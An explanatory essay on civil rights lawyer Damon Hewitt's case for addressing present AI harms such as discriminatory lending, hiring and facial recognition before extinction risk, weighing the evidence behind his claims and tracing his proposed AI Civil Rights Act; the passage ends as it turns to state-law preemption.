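# Damon Hewitt's argument for putting present AI harms before speculative risks

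## Who Damon Hewitt is and what he has said about AI

Damon T. Hewitt is an American civil rights lawyer and the president and executive director of the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, a nonpartisan nonprofit that works for racial justice through lawsuits and policy. Since 2022 he has argued before Congress, at the White House and in the press that automated systems already harm Black people and other people of colour through discrimination, surveillance and disinformation. He wants lawmakers to address those harms now.

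His argument bears on a wider dispute about which AI dangers deserve attention first. Present harms are those that AI systems already in use are causing, such as wrongful arrests or biased refusals of credit. Existential risk is the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent, worldwide loss of human control. Some critics call existential risk a "speculative risk", meaning a harm that people forecast but that has not yet occurred. Others dispute this label, and Hewitt did not use it in either of his 2023 submissions to the Senate.

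### Career and organisation

Hewitt was a 2001 Skadden Fellow, on a programme that pays young lawyers to do public-interest work. According to the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), by 2022 he had spent more than twenty years in civil rights litigation and policy and had held leadership posts in nonprofit, philanthropic and public bodies. He worked on law enforcement policy under David Paterson, then governor of New York.

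The Lawyers' Committee, which Hewitt leads, dates from June 1963. He told its founding story at a panel of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, transcribed in *Why an Equity Lens Is Critical in the Design and Deployment* (2024). Nine days after a gunman killed Medgar Evers, the NAACP's field secretary in Mississippi, President John F. Kennedy called together almost 250 lawyers and asked lawyers in private practice to join the work of civil rights. The Committee still relies on private firms, which have given it more than a million hours of free legal work in the past decade. Hewitt calls these lawyers "private attorneys general", meaning private people who enforce public rights by going to court.

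Two parts of the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law inform Hewitt's views on AI. *Written Statement of Damon T. Hewitt* (Hewitt, 2023), a submission to the Senate, explains that the organisation's Digital Justice Initiative deals with predatory data practices, discriminatory algorithms and other online harms that fall hardest on people of colour. Its voting rights staff convene Election Protection, a coalition of more than 300 groups that runs telephone hotlines for voters. Callers alerted the organisation to the racially targeted robocalls of 2020, which Hewitt later made the basis of his case about AI and elections. The organisation also asks the public for views on AI to guide its lawsuits and advocacy.

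### The setting in 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, and it spread so quickly that legislators were discussing AI within months. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. According to the University of Notre Dame, the statement drew "a flood of criticism", with critics asking whether the warning was alarmist or exaggerated.

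That autumn Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, and Senators Mike Rounds, Martin Heinrich and Todd Young held a series of themed meetings with business and civil society leaders, called the AI Insight Forums. The forum on elections and democracy, the fifth by the count of the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, took place on 8 November. A separate forum on 6 December covered risk, alignment and "doomsday scenarios". Hewitt spoke at the elections forum and his topic was largely set by the invitation, so the fact that he didn't mention extinction there is weak evidence of what he thinks about it.

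### His statements from 2022 to 2026

Hewitt's position predates both ChatGPT and the extinction statement, so it cannot have begun as a reply to the statement. In September 2022 he attended a White House listening session on technology platforms, and he told CEPA afterwards that he was the only civil rights voice in the room. His basic principle was that rights people have in person should also hold online, and he included privacy because "privacy rights are civil rights". Much of the interview concerns social media companies whose algorithms, he said, connect people with white supremacist content. But he also raised crime prediction software that overestimates the danger from Black and Latino people and underestimates the danger from white people. He was already asking Congress for legislation, in this case a data privacy bill.

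A year later President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI, and the Los Angeles Sentinel published Hewitt's response on 2 November 2023. Part of it also appears in Skadden Fellowships' *Damon Hewitt Evaluates Biden's Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Hewitt welcomed AI as a potentially "powerful tool" for the prosperity of Black and Brown people and called for immediate guardrails, including further protection against bias and harmful police uses. In nearly all his statements, he treats AI's benefits as real but conditional on rules that do not yet exist.

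At the elections forum on 8 November, Hewitt mainly argued that AI makes it cheaper, faster and easier to deceive Black voters. He started from the 2020 robocalls, which two men with modest means had aimed at Black neighbourhoods. He wrote that people running similar campaigns could use commercial data and machine learning to target individuals instead of zip codes, and generative AI to clone a trusted voice and produce messages in many languages almost instantly. He added that such campaigns exploit a distrust that past injustice has given Black Americans good reason to feel, and that people who can no longer tell true from false may give up on politics.

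Hewitt began his section on solutions by observing that technology has moved faster than democratic institutions, then added, "The problems of AI are here. Its promise is elusive." In context, he is comparing harms that have arrived with benefits that have not, though readers coming from the extinction debate will probably hear a rebuke to people who worry about the far future. His next sentence is about achieving AI's potential, which he thinks requires action by Congress and accountability from companies. He then set out principles for legislation, including a ban on algorithmic discrimination and a duty of care, which is a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to keep a product from harming people.

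On 13 December 2023, Hewitt gave his fullest account of his views on AI to the Senate Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on competition, antitrust and consumer rights. Senator Amy Klobuchar presided. The committee's witness list in *The New Invisible Hand* (2023) also includes Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, and Roger Alford, a law professor at Notre Dame.

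Hewitt (2023), in *Senate Judiciary Subcommittee Issues Testimony From Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights*, traced algorithmic discrimination to the data that automated systems use. Algorithmic discrimination means worse treatment or worse results for a protected group when an automated system makes or shapes a decision. Segregation and redlining, the practice of marking off Black neighbourhoods as unfit for home loans, left lasting differences in wealth, schooling and health, and the data companies collect record those differences. An algorithm that searches the data for useful correlations will often treat the results of discrimination as an individual's traits and preferences, even if nobody intends harm. People turned down by an algorithm may never learn that one was involved, and people who need a home, a job or insurance often cannot avoid them. Hewitt concluded that consumers cannot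 protect themselves by shopping elsewhere, and that Congress has to act for them.

By December 2024 Donald Trump had won the presidential election and the prospects for such a law had become uncertain. On 9 December Hewitt joined the panel at Brookings, where the moderator, the sociologist Nicol Turner Lee, asked what kept him up at night. He replied that the United States has had racial discrimination in its public schools, police and elections for as long as it has had those institutions. He said AI systems used in them can improve matters, preserve the status quo or make things much worse, and he did not consider preserving the status quo neutral. He named facial recognition and lending as particular worries.

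In the same discussion, Hewitt called his approach harm reduction. He said that lawyers who fight structural racism know they will not end it in their lifetimes, so they work to limit the damage. The term covers his own dealings with government and industry, including a seat on a Homeland Security advisory board. Courtney Radsch, a fellow panellist who studies journalism and technology, objected that harm reduction accepts the systems as they are and does nothing about the few companies that decide what to build. Hewitt replied that a toaster is more regulated than AI, and pointed to a model bill from his organisation that would put duties on companies before any harm occurs. This partly answers Radsch's objection, since such rules would affect how systems are designed, but it does less to address the concentration of power that Radsch had in mind. Hewitt did not mention extinction or loss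 of control during the panel.

In January 2025, days into Trump's second term, Hewitt told the reporter April Ryan that the threat of unregulated AI to civil rights and national security remained a top priority, and that only the "strategy" would change. His organisation had taken its data on AI bias to the major presidential campaigns in 2024 and was now trying to reach Trump's officials. He feared that the new government would invite companies to act without restraint. Although he mentioned national security, the conversation stayed on bias rather than a broader set of dangers. Jake Sullivan, Biden's outgoing national security adviser, had just told Ryan that biased AI could weaken social cohesion, and Hewitt welcomed the acknowledgement.

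In September 2026 Hewitt was one of seven contributors to Akinwumi, Burrows and colleagues' *Our Tech, Our Future* (2026), a collection from the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, a coalition of US civil rights groups. His essay is titled "Why State Law is Critical to Holding Tech Companies Accountable and Protecting Civil Rights". In 2023 he had addressed his requests to Congress, and the move to the states is the clearest shift in his public position over these years. His organisation also uses the courts, and on 17 November 2026 it sued over a false alert from an AI gun-detection system, after which armed police handcuffed Black teenagers at a Maryland school. According to the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's announcement, *Lawyers' Committee Files Lawsuit on Behalf of Black Students Detained and Searched* (2026), the system had mistaken a bag of chips for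 a firearm, and armed police came even though school and police officials had cancelled the alert.

### Whether he sets present harms against existential risk

Hewitt contrasted present AI harms with speculative risks once, in the conclusion of his December 2023 testimony. He wrote that people often describe the threats of AI as "matters of futuristic science fiction", while algorithmic tools "are already harming Black people and other communities of color every day". He then noted the growing concern that AI could threaten humanity's existence and quoted Vice President Kamala Harris, who had said in a speech on the future of AI in London on 1 November that there are "additional threats that also demand our action". These threats are already causing harm and, in Harris's words, "to many people, also feel existential".

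Hewitt's sharpest phrase on the subject, "science fiction," is a remark about how other people talk, though it is easy to read as scorn. He named no one, and he did not claim that forecasts of catastrophe are false or that the people who make them are acting in bad faith. His quotation from Harris is also evidence against reading him as scornful. She described an "additional" threat, one on top of the dangers to humanity's existence, which she had told the same audience were profound and called for global action. Plenty of critics were dismissing those dangers in 2023, and Hewitt could have quoted one of them if he had wanted to do the same. He chose a politician who took both kinds of threat seriously and wanted the neglected kind to get its share of attention.

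Harris's last phrase also uses "existential" differently from the debate over AI, where the word refers to the fate of humanity as a whole. In the passage Hewitt quoted, it refers to what a danger means to the person facing it, for whom losing a home or liberty may be as serious as anything can be. This is a forceful moral point about whose emergencies count. It does not help estimate how likely extinction is, but Hewitt did not offer it for that purpose.

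Hewitt's comparison of present harms with existential risk takes up two sentences and a quotation at the end of long testimony, and the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law left it out of its summary of the day. The organisation chose as its main quotation his claim that algorithmic discrimination is "already denying millions of Americans equal opportunity in our economy". The comparison was evidently not what he and his colleagues most wanted senators to remember.

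The evidence that Hewitt puts present harms first comes mainly from what he stresses and what he asks for, and it is consistent. When Turner Lee asked what worried him most, he spoke about schools, policing, voting, lending and facial recognition. That answer is stronger evidence than his silence at the elections forum, although Turner Lee had asked for his view as a civil rights lawyer. The safeguards he requested in 2023 were likewise for voters, borrowers, tenants and job applicants. He has not said that work on existential risk should stop or wait, or that it takes money and attention away from the people he represents, though other critics of the extinction debate do say such things.

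Hewitt does not object to forecasting. Much of his elections statement is about things that had not happened when he wrote it, such as fake recordings of every candidate in the last days of a campaign, or a false message on polling day that a polling station has lost power and the vote has moved to tomorrow. Hewitt thought these harms deserved legislation in advance, because remedies after an election come too late for the voters who stayed at home. His forecasts start from something that has already happened to identifiable people, in this case 85,000 robocalls, and go a short way beyond it.

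## The harms he points to and the evidence for them

### From segregation to software

Hewitt's causal argument starts with segregation and redlining, which still affect the data companies collect. He calls redlining the "analog version" of a discriminatory algorithm because it made race and geography part of a formula for distributing housing subsidies.

A proxy is a piece of data, such as a zip code, that stands in for race. A lender can delete race from its records before it trains a model to predict who will repay, but if zip code, savings and debts all vary with race, the model's predictions will too.

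At the Brookings panel in 2024, Hewitt also argued that software working from flawed data speeds up decisions and removes the moments when a person might have noticed something unusual about a case. He admitted that he couldn't say AI makes results worse in every use. But existing results already contain discrimination, so he does not consider a system neutral if it merely reproduces them.

One of his examples, online pricing, shows how the steps fit together. A retailer might charge $14 for a stapler if the shopper lives near a rival's store and $16 otherwise, because a shopper with no rival nearby is less likely to go elsewhere. The formula uses only distances, but segregation and redlining left many low-income Black neighbourhoods with few shops, so people there will more often see the higher price. This can happen without anyone at the company knowing or caring about race, and deleting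 a race field would not change it. The same formula would also overcharge white families in remote rural areas, since distance is only a rough proxy for race. The prices here are invented, but Hewitt cites a 2012 *Wall Street Journal* investigation of the real practice.

The historical part of this argument is hard to dispute. It takes data from each field to determine how much discrimination automated systems add and whether they do worse than the people they replace.

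### Mortgages

Hewitt told the Senate that "mortgage approval algorithms" were 80 percent more likely to reject Black applicants than similar white applicants, according to a review of more than two million applications.

The Markup, a nonprofit newsroom that investigates technology, carried out the review, and Martinez (2021) explains the method in *How We Investigated Racial Disparities in Federal Mortgage Data*. He and his colleague Lauren Kirchner started with the 2019 records that federal law requires lenders to file. They kept about 2.4 million applications for conventional loans, which the government does not insure, from people buying a home to live in. They then used logistic regression, which estimates how each factor changes the odds of a yes-or-no result while the other factors stay fixed. Their 17 factors included race, income, loan amount, debt relative to income and the share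 of the property's value that the applicant wanted to borrow. With the other factors held equal, the odds of denial were 1.8 times as high for Black applicants as for white applicants, 1.7 times as high for Native American applicants, 1.5 times for Asian and Pacific Islander applicants and 1.4 times for Latino applicants.

Odds 1.8 times as high do not make a denial exactly 80 percent more likely. If lenders turn down 8 percent of white applicants, those odds mean a denial rate of about 13.5 percent for Black applicants, which is about 70 percent higher. This discrepancy matters less than the lenders' objection that the analysis left out credit scores and credit histories. Martinez agreed that scores matter, but the government withholds them from the public to protect applicants' privacy. The omission could explain part of the gap, since the median score of white applicants for the main type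 of conventional loan was 35 points higher than that of Black applicants.

Government economists can see the confidential credit scores. Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo (2024), in *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, used them to study nearly nine million applications from 2018 and 2019. Lenders denied 18 percent of Black applicants and 8 percent of white applicants. When the economists compared applicants with similar scores, debts, down payments and other characteristics, the gap shrank from about 9 percentage points to 2. They also found signs that risk factors missing from their data, such as cash reserves, explain some of the remaining gap. Lewis-Faupel and Tenev (2024), two economists at a federal bank regulator, are less inclined to attribute the remaining gap to missing factors. In *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Mortgage Lending*, they calculated that a missing factor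 as influential as the credit score could not account for the whole approval gap. However, they did not test for discrimination, and they present their figures as an upper limit on its effect across the market.

Hewitt's phrase "mortgage approval algorithms" goes beyond what the Markup's study measured, because the evidence doesn't show that an algorithm made the decisions. Most lenders run applications through underwriting software, which recommends whether to approve them, but a human underwriter makes the final decision. The public records that the Markup used omit the software's recommendations. Martinez told Marketplace (2021), a business radio programme, that biased algorithms are a crucial driver of the disparities but that there is "still certainly a human element".

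Bhutta and colleagues could see the software's recommendations, and their results do not fully support either side. The main programs are not allowed to use race or neighbourhood, but the economists calculated that if lenders had followed the software, the gap between Black and white denial rates would still have been about 9 percentage points. This fits Hewitt's account of old disadvantage passing through a formula that does not use race. But among otherwise similar applicants, lenders were also more likely to reject a minority applicant whom the software had approved, and to approve a white applicant whom it had not.

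Older research supports the same conclusion. *Minority Borrowers Pay More, Even under Algorithmic Lending*, a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, reports that lenders who met applicants in person rejected minority applicants about 6 percent more often than comparable white ones, while algorithmic lenders showed no such difference. Hewitt cites the same research for its other main finding, that Black and Latino borrowers pay $250 million to $500 million a year in extra interest, but leaves out the result on rejections. That result counts against his suggestion that less human contact makes decisions less fair, at least for this kind of loan.

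Much of the disagreement is about what counts as discrimination. Bhutta and colleagues define it as treating two applicants with the same finances differently because of race, and they find little of it. Hewitt also counts worse results for a protected group, so by his definition the full 9 points matter. The economists accept that differences in credit scores and debts come partly from discrimination elsewhere, such as in the job market. Hewitt thinks a lender can do wrong by using a credit score that predicts repayment but also reflects that discrimination. This question is harder, and the mortgage data cannot settle it.

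Newer software could bring race back into lending decisions more directly. Public Citizen's *Study finds large language models produce racial disparities in mortgage lending* describes an experiment in which researchers gave language models real loan applications and changed only the applicant's race and credit score. The models recommended more denials and higher interest rates for Black applicants, but the researchers also found that the disparities can be eliminated. The experiment does not show what banks are doing.

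### Hiring

Evidence on hiring is better in one respect, because researchers have seen the software's own decisions. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) draws on records from pymetrics, a company that screens job applicants for employers. The records cover about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions between December 2018 and December 2022. Applicants play online games that measure traits such as willingness to take risks and speed of thought. A model then compares each applicant's play with that of at least 50 people who already do the job, and either recommends the applicant or does not. Employers rarely look further at applicants who are not recommended.

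US regulators have a rough test for such screening. They divide one group's pass rate by that of the group with the highest rate, and a statistically significant result below 0.8 can prompt an investigation. Across all applications, the software recommended 52.5 percent of Black applicants and 58.3 percent of white ones, a ratio of 0.90, which passes. But people apply for particular jobs, and when the researchers tested each position separately, about 11 percent of the positions failed the test for Black applicants. Those positions received about 26 percent of all applications from Black people. If the software had recommended Black applicants for those positions at the same rate as the most successful group, it would have recommended another 11,513 of their applications.

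The games included no questions about names or zip codes, and pymetrics tried to remove bias from every model it built. Disparities appeared anyway, which is good evidence for Hewitt's claim that leaving race out is not enough. His historical explanation also fits, since a model trained on current employees may learn any bias that shaped the workforce, but the study did not trace the disparities to that cause.

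Bommasani and colleagues found a second harm that Hewitt's account of proxies does not cover. When many employers buy screening software from one company, an applicant rejected by one of its models is more likely to be rejected by the others. Among people who applied to ten positions, the software rejected 4 percent from all ten, more than would be expected by chance. The researchers then looked at an earlier experiment in which economists had sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American firms. Rejections there followed the pattern expected if employers decided independently. Shared software is therefore the most likely source of the extra rejections, though the two sets of jobs differed in several ways.

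Only about 40 percent of the study's applicants stated their race, the records end in 2022, and nobody checked whether the games predict good work. A failed ratio is a reason to investigate an employer but does not prove that it broke the law. The study also does not show that the software was worse than human recruiters. The economists who sent the 83,000 invented applications found discrimination against applicants with distinctively Black names in about 7 percent of positions, but they measured it differently, so the two percentages cannot be directly compared.

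### Facial recognition and the gun alert

At Brookings, Hewitt contrasted a phone that recognises its owner with a system that searches thousands or millions of faces. He said testing had shown that such technologies are "not normed against people with pigmentation like mine". The difference in scale matters because searching more faces produces more false matches. A system that wrongly matches one in 100,000 pairs of faces will seldom unlock a phone for a stranger, but a police search through a million photographs would wrongly match about ten innocent people.

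The best-known test supports much of what he said about skin colour. In 2019 the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government laboratory, tested 189 face recognition algorithms. Many wrongly matched Black and Asian faces 10 to 100 times as often as white ones when comparing one photograph with another. But the systems varied widely, and some of the most accurate showed little difference between groups when searching large databases. Hewitt's claim holds for many systems of that period, but not all of them.

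At Brookings, Turner Lee described the case of Porcha Woodruff, whom Detroit police arrested for robbery in front of her children when she was eight months pregnant. Facial recognition had falsely matched her to the suspect through a 2015 photograph, and the woman who committed the crime was not pregnant. By January 2025 the *Washington Post* had found at least eight people in the United States, most of them Black, who were wrongfully arrested after such matches. The newspaper concluded that police could have ruled out most of the eight with ordinary checks, such as looking into an alibi. Eight is a small number for a whole country, but it is a minimum, because police often do not tell defendants that they used the technology.

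More accurate facial recognition would not fully address Hewitt's concerns. Courtney Radsch, the panellist who had challenged him on harm reduction, warned that improving the technology could also improve surveillance, including of protesters. Hewitt replied that he agreed "100%".

Hewitt's organisation has taken its concerns about surveillance to court in *Allen v. Omnilert*, its lawsuit over the false gun alert in Maryland. Its four clients were waiting for a lift home after football practice at Kenwood High School, near Baltimore, on 20 October 2025. According to a timeline published by Baltimore County Public Schools (2025), Omnilert's software, which scans the school's camera feeds for guns, raised an alert at 7:04 p.m. Officials reviewed the image and cancelled the alert within two minutes. At 7:17 the principal reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called the local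 station. The first police officer arrived at 7:23.

The software made the first mistake. It put the probability of a gun at 90 percent, according to the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law. Omnilert told the Baltimore Sun (2025) that the alert was a "false positive" but that the system had responded as designed. This defence is fair in a narrow sense, since the design relies on people to catch such errors, and officials did catch this one.

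What the people involved did is partly in dispute. *Omnilert*, a page about the case by the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, summarises the complaint. The complaint alleges that Omnilert's reviewers missed the error and passed the alert on, and that the principal later sent the police officer a screenshot without checking whether the alert was still active. Officers then drew their guns, ordered the boys to their knees, handcuffed them and searched them. Griffith (2026), in *Students sue Baltimore County schools*, quotes the complaint's charge that officials had "no standards or protocols" against false alerts. The Lawyers' Committee also says that officials knew the system regularly raised false alerts. No court has ruled on any of this. Maryland's inspector general for education has investigated, and the school district told The Baltimore Banner that the resulting report affirms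 the district's account.

The case is strong evidence of a present harm but weaker evidence of algorithmic discrimination. The students accuse the police of an unlawful stop and search, school officials of inadequate procedures and Omnilert of negligence. In their public summary, the students' lawyers do not claim that the software reports guns more often when the person is Black. The case also complicates Hewitt's worry about too little human contact. At least five people handled the alert before police arrived, and the danger arose because people still took the automated warning seriously after others had withdrawn it.

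### Robocalls and the election forecast

Hewitt built his elections statement on robocalls made to Black neighbourhoods in 2020, which involved no generative AI. Jack Burkman and Jacob Wohl sent them in the name of a group they called Project 1599. The recording told listeners that voting by mail would put them in a public database, which police would use to find people with outstanding warrants, credit card companies to collect debts and health officials to force vaccinations. Hewitt told the senators that the two men hired a Black voice actor so that listeners would trust the message. The actor cost a few hundred dollars and the calls about $1,000.

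Hewitt's organisation sued in *National Coalition on Black Civic Participation v. Wohl*. A federal court ordered the calls to stop, and in March 2023 it ruled that the scheme had intimidated voters in violation of the Voting Rights Act and the Ku Klux Klan Act of 1871. Burkman and Wohl settled the case in April 2024, agreeing to pay up to $1.25 million. A court has therefore found that this harm occurred, which is not true of the Omnilert claims.

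Hewitt's claims about AI, from cloned voices to the targeting of individuals, were forecasts based on that precedent. His figures suggest that cost was never the main obstacle. He said a list of Black voters costs 8 cents or more per person, so names for all 85,000 calls would cost at least $6,800, several times the cost of the original calls. AI would help people like Burkman and Wohl more by adding speed, languages and borrowed credibility than by saving them money.

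Part of the forecast came true within three months. In January 2024, thousands of New Hampshire voters received calls in which an AI copy of President Biden's voice urged them not to vote in the state's primary. A political consultant had arranged the calls cheaply, much as Hewitt had predicted. However, they went to Democrats in a mostly white state and did not single out Black voters.

Nothing on the scale of the last-minute fakes that Hewitt had imagined shaped the 2024 result. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, examined 78 political deepfakes from elections around the world in *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024). Half were not meant to deceive, and the makers of the deceptive ones could have produced something similar without AI at modest cost. The Wohl calls illustrate the second point.

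The calm of 2024 is limited reassurance about the November 2026 midterms, because the tools had become much better by then. It is also little evidence about the specific harm Hewitt fears, because researchers find deepfakes mainly when they spread in public. A false call to a few thousand Black voters on polling day might leave no trace unless someone reported it, as voters did in 2020.

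## The laws he wants and what has become of them

Hewitt wants Congress to pass one law covering the automated decisions that control people's access to homes, loans, jobs and insurance. At the elections forum in November 2023, he gave senators five principles for it. In his Judiciary Committee testimony five weeks later, he explained each one and added a sixth, on enforcement.

### What the rules would require

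A hypothetical example shows what each principle would mean in practice. A software company sells landlords a score that uses credit files and court records to predict whether an applicant will miss rent. Under the proposals, the company is the "developer", and a landlord who buys the score and rejects every applicant who scores below a cutoff is the "deployer".

Hewitt's first principle is a ban on algorithmic discrimination, including disparate impact, the legal term for a practice that looks neutral but does more harm to a protected group. Suppose the tenant score's cutoff admits 80 percent of white applicants and 60 percent of Black applicants. A rejected Black applicant could challenge the score without proving that anyone meant to discriminate, but the gap alone would not decide the case. In employment law, according to Tech Policy Press' *Congress Is About to Hand Corporate America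 a License to Discriminate*, an employer can defend a practice by showing that its operations need it, but loses if it passed over a less harmful alternative. A dispute over the tenant score would probably depend on whether another version predicts missed rent as well with a smaller gap. Hewitt took his wording from the American Data Privacy and Protection Act, a bipartisan bill that a House committee approved 53 to 2 in 2022 but that never became law.

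His second principle is testing before and after release. The *Online Civil Rights Act*, a model bill that his organisation, the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, published in December 2023, sets out the steps. The companies first check briefly whether the score could plausibly cause harm. A tool that helps decide who gets a home almost always could, so they must then hire an independent auditor to examine how the score works, how it might discriminate and how to reduce the danger. Software that schedules repairs would usually need only the brief check. Once the score is in use, the landlord assesses it every year and the developer reviews the results. Both report to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, and post summaries online.

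The third principle, a duty of care, would make the companies liable if the score is not safe and effective. Under the model bill, "safe" means they have done the required testing and taken reasonable steps to prevent harm, and "effective" means the score works as they intended and advertised. This would cover failures unrelated to race. If the software attaches a stranger's eviction record to an applicant with a similar name, the score has failed even if such mix-ups happen to everyone equally often. The duty also rules out off-label use, such as an employer buying the score to screen job applicants. Much would depend on what a regulator or court considers reasonable, such as how large a gap between groups may remain after the developer has tried to reduce it.

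Transparency, the fourth principle, would first require a short notice telling applicants that the landlord uses a score and why. Federal law already requires landlords to tell people when a screening report has led to a refusal, so Hewitt's other transparency proposals would change more. He wants a regulator to decide when companies must also give a personal explanation and allow an appeal. In some circumstances, the model bill would let applicants ask for a human decision instead.

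The fifth principle, data protection, would limit the developer to the personal data it reasonably needs to produce the score. The developer would need an applicant's express consent before training on that person's file, and applicants could see, correct or delete their records. These limits could make the required testing harder, because an auditor cannot compare results by race without knowing people's race. Hewitt acknowledged the problem in his testimony, but argued that people will share such details if the law stops companies from using them for anything else. That may be optimistic, since most applicants in the pymetrics hiring records did not state their race, but those applicants had no such legal protection. A consent rule could also leave developers with training data that over-represents people who trust them.

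### Who would enforce them

Hewitt wants enforcement by a federal agency with power to write rules, by state attorneys general and by the people harmed. A private right of action would let those people sue without waiting for a government agency. He justified this right to the Senate by saying that no government could evaluate every advance in AI or bring every case, and that Black people have historically been unable to rely on agencies to defend their rights.

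His second reason has become stronger since he gave it. In April 2025 President Trump announced that his administration would "eliminate the use of disparate-impact liability in all contexts", as the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *When Machines Discriminate* (2026) recounts. A president can tell agencies to stop bringing such cases but cannot repeal the civil rights statutes, so people can still sue on their own where those statutes allow it.

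A case Turner Lee described at Brookings shows that such suits can work. Mary Louis, a Black woman with a housing voucher, sued SafeRent Solutions, which sells landlords a score much like the invented one. She complained that the score ignored her voucher, even though the voucher guaranteed much of her rent. SafeRent settled in November 2024 for about $2.2 million without admitting wrongdoing, so no court decided whether the score was discriminatory.

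The settlement also weakens one of Hewitt's arguments for a new law. He told senators that if existing laws and agency resources were sufficient, algorithmic discrimination would not be pervasive. But discrimination can persist under a good law if few people enforce it, and Louis sued under existing laws. Hewitt's argument is stronger where current law has gaps. In *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), the Supreme Court held that private people cannot sue over disparate impact under Title VI, the part of the Civil Rights Act that covers schools, police departments and others that receive federal money. Only the government can bring those cases, so nobody else can bring them if it stops. A statute that explicitly gives private people the right to sue would close that gap for the systems it covers.

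Lawsuits alone could not make the scheme work, however. *AI Civil Rights Act*, a campaign page from Hewitt's organisation, the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, acknowledges the problem: "You often don't know you were harmed until it's too late." A rejected tenant needs the notice to learn that a score exists and the audit to learn whether it treats groups differently. Under the model bill, the audit reports go to the FTC, which would also write the detailed rules. Commissioners hostile to disparate-impact claims could write weak rules and ignore the reports, and private suits would only partly make up for that.

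### From a model bill to the AI Civil Rights Act

The model bill drew on earlier proposals in Congress, California and the District of Columbia. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law announced it with endorsements from the NAACP, the National Urban League and other long-established civil rights groups. The timing looked good because Schumer had told reporters in November 2023 that AI legislation was months away (Miller, 2024, *Imagining the Possibilities for an Online Civil Rights Act*).

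In May 2024 the four senators who had run the forums, calling themselves the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group, published a roadmap instead of a bill. Their firmest recommendation was to spend at least $32 billion a year on non-defence AI innovation. On civil rights, they wrote that existing laws need to apply to AI "consistently and effectively", and they encouraged committees to look for gaps and fill them "as needed". They acknowledged only that "some have concerns about the potential for disparate impact", and asked committees to explore how AI may affect parts of the population differently, "both positively and negatively". On liability, they suggested that committees consider whether new standards were needed.

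Hewitt called the roadmap "more like a treadmill", because it had taken a lot of effort and made little progress. He complained that the senators had mentioned issues civil rights groups consistently raise but had recommended no legislative steps to address them, TheHub.news reported that month. His organisation also objected that they had left out AI in policing, criminal justice and immigration. His criticism is fair on discrimination, where the senators proposed no rule that a developer of tenant scores would have to follow. It is too sweeping on privacy, because they supported a comprehensive federal law that would limit data collection and deal with consent, which is close to Hewitt's fifth principle.

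The senators were hardly firmer about long-term risk. Their introduction mentions "potential doomsday scenarios", and they asked committees to consider rules based on what AI systems can do, taking short-, medium- and long-term risks into account. They also wanted committees to define artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most tasks, and to estimate how likely and how dangerous it is. None of this would have bound a company either. Concern about extinction did not displace discrimination in the roadmap, since the senators left both to committees and the only large sum they proposed was for research and innovation. Hewitt did not blame concern about extinction for the result.

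That September Senator Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, turned much of the model bill into the *Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2024*. His bill kept the ban on discrimination, the evaluations, the standards for developers and deployers, the notices and the private right of action, but dropped the title on data protection. The model bill would also have let people request an explanation in high-risk cases, which Markey's bill replaced with a study of explanations. A rejected rental applicant could still have sued under Markey's version, but the developer would have faced fewer limits on how it handled applicants' data. At Brookings that December Hewitt said that Markey had adopted "most components" of the model, and he was careful to credit the limits on data collection to his own organisation's text.

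The 2024 bill lapsed when that Congress ended. Markey and Representative Yvette Clarke reintroduced it on 2 December 2025, and Hewitt joined them at the press conference. In its statement that day, the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law (2025) quoted him as saying that the bill would deliver "human-centered guardrails". LegiScan's page on the Senate version, *Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025* (2025), lists five sponsors, all Democrats, and no action since the bill went to the Commerce Committee the day it was introduced. The House version has not moved either. Both will lapse when this Congress ends in January 2027. Democrats will then control the House, which makes a hearing more likely, but the bill would still need the signature of a president who has told agencies to abandon one of the bill's central ideas.

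### Harm reduction and the power of a few companies

Hewitt pursues such partial gains as a form of harm reduction. At Brookings, Turner Lee asked him whether some uses of AI should be off limits. He said there are red lines, "some brighter red than others", so harm reduction does not commit him to accepting every system. But most of his answer was about influence. He described the Homeland Security board on which he sat with Sam Altman of OpenAI and the head of Delta Air Lines. He said that technology companies and other corporations dominated the board, and that he had joined to influence its work, not to approve whatever it produced.

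Courtney Radsch objected that harm reduction accepts existing systems. Her reason was that a few companies control the computing power, data and skilled staff that AI requires, and use the resulting profit to gain political influence. This, she said, leaves advocates working "far downstream" on products they had no part in choosing. She compared people like herself and Hewitt to peons at a table of giant thrones. She wanted to make room for companies with other business models that would protect privacy and build in equity from the outset.

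Hewitt answered that regulation is itself a form of power. He conceded that limits on data collection are "a little bit of harm reduction", but said they also cut off the supply of data before companies can use it as they wish. Later he told a member of the audience that representation at the table is not enough, and that few Black people had been at the table he had described.

His reply works for the tenant score because the audit comes before the landlord can use the product. Turner Lee added that lenders and health care firms use AI too, not only the largest companies, and that breaking up a technology giant would do little for someone misjudged by a small screening firm.

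Radsch's objection is harder to answer when many landlords buy the same score. The hiring records showed that when employers use the same software, they can repeatedly turn away the same people, and even a thorough audit of one product could miss this. Hewitt's rules would make each product safer without adding suppliers. They might even reduce the number of suppliers, because a large company can pay for independent audits more easily than a new one can.

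### The fight over state law

With Congress stalled, the states have written most of the new rules. MeriTalk, a government technology news outlet, cites a count of about 100 AI-related measures that 38 states adopted or enacted in their 2025 sessions. As a result, the main contest over AI regulation became preemption, or whether federal law should override state law.

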